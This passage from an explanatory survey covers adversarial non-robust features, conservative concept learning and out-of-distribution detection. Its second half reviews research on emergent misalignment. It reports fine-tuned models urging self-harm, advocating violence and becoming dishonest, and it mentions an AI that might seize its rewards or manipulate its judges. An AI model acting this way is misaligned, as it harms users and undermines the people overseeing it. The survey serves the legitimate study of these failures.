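| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with one fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

In the last row, a network that had learned from visible shapes would call ordinary dogs "cats" and score below chance, which is 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The actual network scored 43.7 percent, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations. Those alterations therefore contained patterns that also distinguish real cats from other things.

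Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. With two classes, y = +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test. Like the bird feeder, it is a shortcut, but nobody can find it by looking at the pictures. A network's concept of a cat can therefore include patterns that no person would notice.

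The main result has held up, though it explains less than the title suggests. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and again found that networks could learn from the relabelled pictures. But they found that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one network's weights. When altered pictures fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, ordinary changes such as flips and crops led the network to classify about 86 percent of them correctly again. After the same changes, it still misclassified 95 percent of standard adversarial examples. Very small alterations exploited one network's quirks more often than larger ones did.

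Another of the 2019 claims now looks weaker. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it made networks much harder to fool. In the 2026 repeat, a network trained this way classified only 2.0 percent of attacked pictures correctly at a common attack strength, compared with 61.6 percent for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues found that the supposedly robust pictures still contained non-robust features.

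Researchers also disagree about how far these patterns should count as features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that they are less useful than ordinary visual features because networks don't learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) says there is still no widely accepted explanation of adversarial examples and proposes that they occur because networks represent more features than they have units. On this account, the features overlap, so an attacker can shift one by slightly changing many unrelated ones.

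The two explanations may be connected. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained a tiny network to store 100 features, 30 made strong and 70 made weak, in 20 numbers. Training on adversarial examples made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones. However, an attack could change the input by several times the largest value a weak feature ever took, so storing those features was of little use.

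### Keeping a concept narrow

High scores for inputs far from the training examples matter more when a system makes things than when it labels them. If it makes a burrito by searching for whatever best fits its concept of one, it runs the same kind of search that produced the fooling images.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes having the system learn a concept that is simple but covers as few cases as possible beyond the known examples. (Arbital was an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment.) Suppose a learner is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. All the rules in the table fit these examples.

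| Rule | How many numbers it covers | Includes 7? | Includes 9? | Includes 21? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | No limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | No | No | No |

The proposal favours one of the middle two rules over the first, which is simple but not conservative, and the last, which is conservative but not simple. The size principle also favours narrow concepts, because they are more probable when the examples are a random sample. A conservative learner, by contrast, would choose a narrow concept even when a broader one was more probable, because wrongly including a case could be much worse than wrongly leaving one out.

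In Arbital's main example, people show a powerful AI system five burritos and five other things, and ask it to make a new burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the other things was a poisoned burrito, the simplest rule that fits the examples may not exclude poison. Adding a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example might not teach the system to avoid ricin, and adding one with ricin might not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. A conservative concept might exclude all three because none of the five good burritos contained anything like them. But if the system searches hard enough for an extreme case, it may still find a dangerous one within the concept's narrow boundary.

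### Learning from good burritos alone

The researcher Jessica Taylor made the idea more precise in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. An idealised learner sees only good burritos and estimates a probability distribution, b, over all possible burritos. A factory can make only some of them, the feasible set f. The system picks at random from the feasible burritos in proportion to their probability under b, instead of looking for the best one. Taylor measures how far this departs from normal burrito-making in bits:

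k = −log₂ Pr_b(f)

Here Pr_b(f) is the probability that a burrito drawn from b is feasible. Restricting the choice to f multiplies the probability of each feasible burrito by 1/Pr_b(f), which equals 2^k. For any kind of harm that can't be negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ 2^k × expected harm from a burrito drawn from b

If the factory can make one burrito in eight, k is 3 and the expected harm is at most eight times as high. If it can make only one in a million, k is about 20 and the guarantee is almost useless.

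Taylor also described the method's problems. Any new way of making burritos produces unusual ones, most of them harmless, so a strict limit on k could prevent the system from making anything. The guarantee also weakens as the system makes more burritos, since ten separate burritos at 3 bits each come to 30 bits, a factor of about a billion. Taylor considered assuming that the examples were random draws from a simple set of good burritos, as the size principle does, but thought this assumed too much about where the examples came from.

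Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, objected that the examples may share an accidental property. Suppose cosmic rays had raised the level of radioactive carbon-14 in all food when people made the training burritos, and the level then fell. Ordinary new burritos would no longer fit b. Suppose also that some training burritos had contained bits of tin foil, so that b allowed for metal. A burrito full of tiny metal machines that filtered out ordinary carbon could then restore the expected proportion of carbon-14. Letting the factory make such burritos would reduce k, so the measure would rate the more dangerous factory as more natural.

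Taylor replied that burritos containing tiny machines would surely be very unnatural too. Armstrong agreed and conceded that he might have chosen a better example, but answered that b made them only improbable while ruling out ordinary burritos completely. Taylor's inequality still holds, since it only compares the system's burritos with draws from b. But b can be wrong about which properties matter, and a conservative learner is especially vulnerable to this because it treats any property that all its examples share as a possible requirement.

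### The intended concept or a judge's verdict?

Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, suggested that the system should consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make the object most likely to be a burrito, not the most burrito-like object. In the number example, 7 would be a good choice because three of the four rules include it, while only one includes 21. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was defending conservative concepts, doubted that this was enough. If the good examples were fresh and the bad ones stale, the most probable burrito might be absurdly fresh. The system might also find an object whose appearance manipulated people into feeling certain that it was a burrito.

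Three days later, Christiano distinguished two aims that the discussion had treated as one. The first is for the system to extend people's intended concept correctly to new cases, which he thought hopeless. The second is for it to predict the verdict of a defined judge, a process that people could actually run to decide whether something is a burrito. He argued that with the second aim, a system that earns rewards from the judge already has a reason to stick to things that are definitely burritos, so nobody needs to design a conservative concept.

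The judge would need to be better at recognising bad burritos than the system was at making them. Christiano thought this might be practical because the judge need not check every burrito. If it checked one in 100, and each check used 50 times as much computing power as making a burrito, the total computing power would rise by only half. Yudkowsky objected that the judge would have to recognise poisons that its builders had never heard of, and that the system might seize control of the rewards instead of earning them. Christiano agreed that simply asking the judge would not be enough, and called this the biggest open problem for his approach.

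### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Most practical work has the more modest goal of detecting inputs that are unlike the training data, so that the system can refuse to answer or ask a person. The usual method, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), is to compute a score and reject inputs on the wrong side of a cutoff.

The simplest score for detecting atypical inputs is the classifier's own confidence. In the example with two bell curves, this score would reject x = 0, which is ambiguous but fairly common, and accept x = 5, which is rare. Estimating how common each input is would reject x = 5, but such estimates are much harder to make for photographs. Hein and colleagues cite studies in which models built to make them gave high probabilities to pictures unlike their training data. Other detectors measure how far an input's representation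 is from the nearest class average. They depend on which differences between inputs the network has kept, and neural collapse removes many of those differences.

Any of these scores needs a cutoff. Tenenbaum notes in *Bayesian Modeling of Human Concept Learning* that a learner can use positive examples alone to estimate how probable an example is, but needs negative ones to set the cutoff, because the right value may differ enormously between concepts.

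Learners can also get negative examples by asking questions. Tzamos describes a method in which a learner proposes new cases and finds out whether they are valid. Given 3, 5, 13 and 89, the learner might propose 7, 8, 15 and 21 and learn that all four are invalid. It could then conclude that valid numbers are both prime and in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the previous two. With a manageable number of questions, the method can make invalid proposals rare. Christiano's judge could answer these questions.

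Detectors work best on the kinds of unusual input they were trained on. Geirhos and colleagues trained one that distinguished synthesised images from photographs with 99.5 percent accuracy. But attackers who know about a detector can often evade it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten detectors.

Even without an attacker, detectors give mixed results. OpenOOD v1.5, a large 2023 comparison of detectors for image classifiers, found that no method was best throughout. Unfamiliar things that resembled the training classes were harder to detect than pictures from unrelated collections. In 2025, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued that detectors based on ordinary classifiers measure the wrong thing. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an airplane as one of them if the picture contains a feature that separates the two animals. A better classifier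 would not by itself remove this problem, though newer detectors may do better on these tests.

A poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one, so even a perfect detector of unusual pictures would not solve the burrito problem. Arbital therefore proposes drawing the boundary around the causes of the pictures. The system would then need to represent what is inside a burrito as well as how it looks.

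## What do language models learn from narrow fine-tuning examples?

An image classifier that starts from random weights has to build its concept of a hummingbird from photographs, but a pretrained language model already has many concepts, including concepts of different kinds of people and how they write. Fine-tuning can therefore lower the loss by making the model rely more on a concept it already has, without teaching it anything new. If that concept covers more than the examples do, the model's answers can change on subjects that don't appear in the examples.

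### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The model then gave some harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it acts against the interests of its users or of people in general.

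Most of the model's answers were still harmless. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance. The 6 percent figure is the fairer estimate because the team picked the eight questions afterwards, for the interesting behaviour they produced.

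Two comparisons narrow down the cause of the broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, so training on code was not enough. When the team kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it as teaching material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

The concept "write insecure code" fits both sets of examples equally well, so if the model had learned only that concept, the framing would have made no difference. But the two sets suggest different kinds of writer. In one, the assistant secretly adds flaws to a stranger's program, and in the other it gives a teacher the insecure code she asked for.

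"Malicious", "deceptive" and "indifferent to harm" all fit the first set better than the second, so the comparison doesn't settle which concept of a writer the model used. Schreiber and Goldstein found a possible clue when they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 points on their general test. They suggest the model may treat handing over insecure code without a warning as a kind of deception.

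How examples are framed also matters when researchers put them in a prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) presented the same harmful answers either as demonstrations of how to reply or as part of a document. In an audited sample where the harmful answers were about sports, human raters judged 26.3 percent of the model's later answers broadly misaligned after demonstrations, compared with 1.3 percent after a document.

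### Evidence about a writer

One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about who is writing. Suppose there are two candidates, a writer who is malicious about everything and one who sabotages code but is otherwise decent. By Bayes' rule,

odds after training = odds before × p(answers | malicious writer) / p(answers | code saboteur)

If both would write the same flawed code, the last fraction is 1 whether there are six examples or 6,000, so the odds stay the same as they were after pretraining. If nine in ten of the code saboteurs in the pretraining text were also malicious elsewhere, the broad concept would still be nine times as likely as the narrow one.

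The usual loss covers only the assistant's answers, not which requests turn up. The size principle therefore doesn't apply here, so the absence of other subjects from the 6,000 code examples isn't evidence against the broad concept.

An ordinary helpful assistant would also write flawed code if a teacher asked for it, so in the teaching version the answers barely change the odds that the writer is malicious rather than helpful. Gradient descent doesn't calculate these odds, however, so the argument describes what a sensible learner would conclude without explaining how a network reaches that conclusion.

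### Outdated bird names

Betley's group found a harmless version of the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, to give outdated names when asked for a species of bird. The model then began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a nineteenth-century persona, meaning a pattern of behaviour that fits a description of a character across many subjects. A question such as "what year is it?" can reveal this persona.

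The model could have fit the examples by learning only to use old names for birds. But most people who used those names in writing lived long ago, and they also wrote about medicine, travel and politics as people did then. If the model shifted towards writing like them, its loss on the bird names would fall, but its writing on other subjects would change too.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes comparison sets for this experiment that use the same requests for a bird species but different answers. Depending on the set, the answers are names used by the nineteenth-century naturalist John James Audubon that are still current, modern names for the birds in the original set, or other modern names. A current name from Audubon is as old as an outdated one, but a modern writer might also use it, so it is weak evidence of when the writer lived. Together, the sets separate the effect of talking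 about birds, or about these particular birds, from the effect of using names that only an older writer would choose.

The bird result depends heavily on the model. Betley's group found a much weaker effect in an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. Where the effect does occur, it is hard to explain as a loss of safety training, because that training wasn't what kept the model from answering as if it were 1850.

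### Is the broad solution easier to learn?

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation based on the training process. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), different harmful training sets move models towards a shared direction that represents general misalignment. This broad solution reaches a lower loss than one specific to the training task, is more stable, and has more influence on how the model handles the kind of text it saw in pretraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same finding as the broad solution being much easier to reach, on measures of efficiency and stability.

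A small invented example shows why a broad solution can be more efficient. Suppose fine-tuning adds a shift towards bad advice, and the size of the shift depends on two features of the question:

shift = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

Let x₁ be a feature that all requests for advice share, and x₂ a feature that only medical questions have. A medical question has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and a financial question has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0. The training examples are all medical questions and require a shift of 1.

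| Solution | w₁ | w₂ | Shift on medical questions | Shift on financial questions | Size of the weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both solutions fit the medical examples perfectly, but the narrow one needs a change about three times as large. When both weights start at zero, gradient descent always changes them in the ratio 3 to 1, so it arrives at the broad solution. To get the narrow one, we would have to penalise any change in the answers to financial questions. An easily available feature has the same advantage in training from scratch, but here pretraining has made the feature available.

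This example explains efficiency but not the stability that Soligo's group found. A small change to the weights would affect the medical answers equally under either solution, so the stability must come from something that an example with only two weights can't capture.

Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning rate schedule while training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. No schedule produced clearly better behaviour outside financial advice at the same or a lower training loss. This fits the claim that narrow solutions are hard to find, but the search covered only one model and one set of examples, and all the runs may have reached the same solution.

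### A persona that was there before

If fine-tuning shifts a model to a concept it already has, researchers should be able to find that concept before fine-tuning. Nadaf tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description.

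Nadaf repeated this with many answers and kept the four directions along which the activity differed most, which together define a subspace. The subspaces for four subjects, including code and sports, had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score about 0.0008. About 82 percent of what they shared lay outside the corresponding subspace for writing style, so the overlap was not mainly due to tone.

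Nadaf then changed the model's activity or its training and counted broadly misaligned answers.

| What Nadaf did | Broadly misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice as usual | 27.7 |
| Removed the persona subspace from the activity throughout fine-tuning | 0.0 |
| Removed a random subspace of the same size instead | 27.5 |
| Added the persona subspace to the model without any fine-tuning | Up to 45.4 |
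| Kept weight updates from following the subspace | 26.6, against 26.7 without the restriction |

As Nadaf added the subspace more strongly, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and then 45.4 percent, while at least 98 percent of the answers stayed coherent. Adding a random direction of the same strength had no such effect, so a structure that existed before the harmful fine-tuning can produce broad misalignment by itself.

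The drop to zero is hard to interpret because removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. Perhaps the narrow behaviour is part of the reckless persona, or perhaps the removal left the model unable to represent any bad character. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish between these explanations. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning had finished cut misalignment by only about a third.

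The failure of the restriction on weight updates doesn't contradict the other results. Activity in a network depends on many weights, so other changes may have produced the same activity indirectly. The two interventions also used different training setups. In the restricted run, the model still learned most of the narrow behaviour, with a score of 0.819.

These results come from one model and one fine-tuning method. Nadaf extracted the subspace after the model's instruction training, so the experiment can't show whether the persona came from pretraining. The random subspace used for comparison had the same number of directions as the persona subspace but was not matched for how much of the model's activity it carried. Nadaf cites Drake and Eberstadt, who removed a persona direction during fine-tuning at two other model sizes and also saw misalignment fall. But when they instead pushed the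 activity away from that direction, misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 24 to 51 percent.

### Other explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training, and that older behaviour returns. Some evidence fits this. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each of a set of chemistry questions from an online forum. Both caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. The upvoted answers give no obvious hint of a malicious writer, so part of the damage may come from fine-tuning itself.

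Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the pretrained models they came from, question by question, and found that the harmlessness of their answers correlated at only about 0.3 on average. The models' average scores usually differed too. If erosion fully explained the misalignment, a misaligned model should behave much like its pretrained model.

Alternatively, the broad effect may be a by-product of overlap between weight updates. Reddy and colleagues computed the weight change that each code example would produce in two fine-tuned models, and compared it with the change from the models' own harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example matched the harmful answers better than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5 percent of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4 percent of the time in a Qwen model, where chance is 50 percent. Both models were already misaligned, so the overlap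 may be a result of the fine-tuning. Nadaf looked at the first training step instead. Insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the teaching version did, by about 7 percent of the push that the two had in common. Harmless chat pushed it further than either, which counts against any theory that relies on overlap alone.

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute broad misalignment to training for too long. In the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping at the last checkpoint before broad misalignment appeared would have kept an average of 93 percent of the insecure-coding task, and at least 90 percent in five of them. However, they counted a checkpoint as safe if it didn't differ significantly from a model trained on secure code, and a test with 720 answers could miss a small effect. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased gradually as the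 training loss fell, which suggests it may start before anyone can measure it.

Some of these explanations are compatible. Training could move a model towards a persona because of that persona's efficiency, and more training could move the model further. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because researchers have tested each explanation on different data, models and training methods.

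### How often does it happen?

The original result recurs in GPT-4o, but many other models do not show it consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, each twice with different random settings. Only two became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. Those two had 235 and 671 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more susceptible. Nadaf's smaller model did not reproduce the framing comparison. Across runs, it gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the teaching version.

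Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 sets of examples and found no clear relation to size, though their largest model had only 70 billion parameters. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items, and expressed each change as

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now always misbehaves. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two were the newest models in the comparison. Newer training may have made models more resistant, but the fine-tuning method also left much of Qwen3.8's unusual design untouched, which could explain its result.

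Measured misalignment depends as much on the test as on the model. After fine-tuning on insecure code, these models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from the original study, but the wider test showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. If all harmful examples led to exactly the same evil persona, the models' behaviour should be more alike. A shared direction could still account for part of the change, with each set of examples adding its own effects.

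*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made models misaligned and that a few good examples seemed to undo this almost at once. Much of that quick recovery depended on the length of the answers in the training data. When the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Small features of the examples unrelated to their meaning, such as answer length, can therefore change how lasting the misalignment looks.

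### Forecasting the side effects

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether a model's behaviour on the training subject predicts its behaviour on others. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable and flattering. They varied the learning rate, the number of examples and other settings, and found that the rates mostly followed

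Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject and p_out the rate on another subject. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 93 percent becomes about 1.5. The values α and β depend on the pair of subjects but were often similar across models.

With invented values of −2 for α and 0.6 for β, a rate of 50 percent on the training subject corresponds to 2 percent elsewhere, 93 percent to 13 percent, and 99.9 percent to 44 percent. The last few percentage points on the training subject can therefore bring most of the change elsewhere, which might be partly why stopping training early helped Schreiber and Goldstein. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because they did not measure progress on the task with a rate of this kind.

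The team tested real forecasts by fitting the line to four models and predicting the fifth. The predictions explained a median of 94 percent of the variation for sycophancy and 67 percent for unsafe advice. Some predictions were badly wrong. The slope β from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

Most training settings did not change the relationship between how strongly a model showed a behaviour on the training subject and how strongly it showed it on other subjects, so they reduced the broad effect mainly by weakening the narrow lesson. Restricting training to the last three layers changed this relationship for unsafe advice. The slope was lower than with the first three layers in all ten pairs of subjects, and models that had learned the narrow behaviour well spread it less. Gradient descent can therefore find narrower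 solutions if researchers limit which layers it can change. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behaviour spread to other subjects almost as strongly as it appeared on the training subject.

To make this kind of forecast, researchers need a fine-tuned model to measure and earlier models to fit the line to, and they must already know which behaviour to look for. For example, someone who measured how often a model used outdated bird names could not work out from the formula that they should ask the model what year it was.

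Ye and colleagues studied that harder problem, predicting a side effect by reading the training data. They cite a case in which examples meant to teach Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest. To get more cases, they used programs to search for ordinary-looking training sets with unexpected effects, and collected 6,575 of them across eight behaviours. In 63 percent of trials on a sample of 64 sets, machine-learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. A leading language model scored 86 percent on the same sets, though larger models were not reliably better. Because the search targeted surprising cases, neither figure measures how well people or models would do on typical fine-tuning data.
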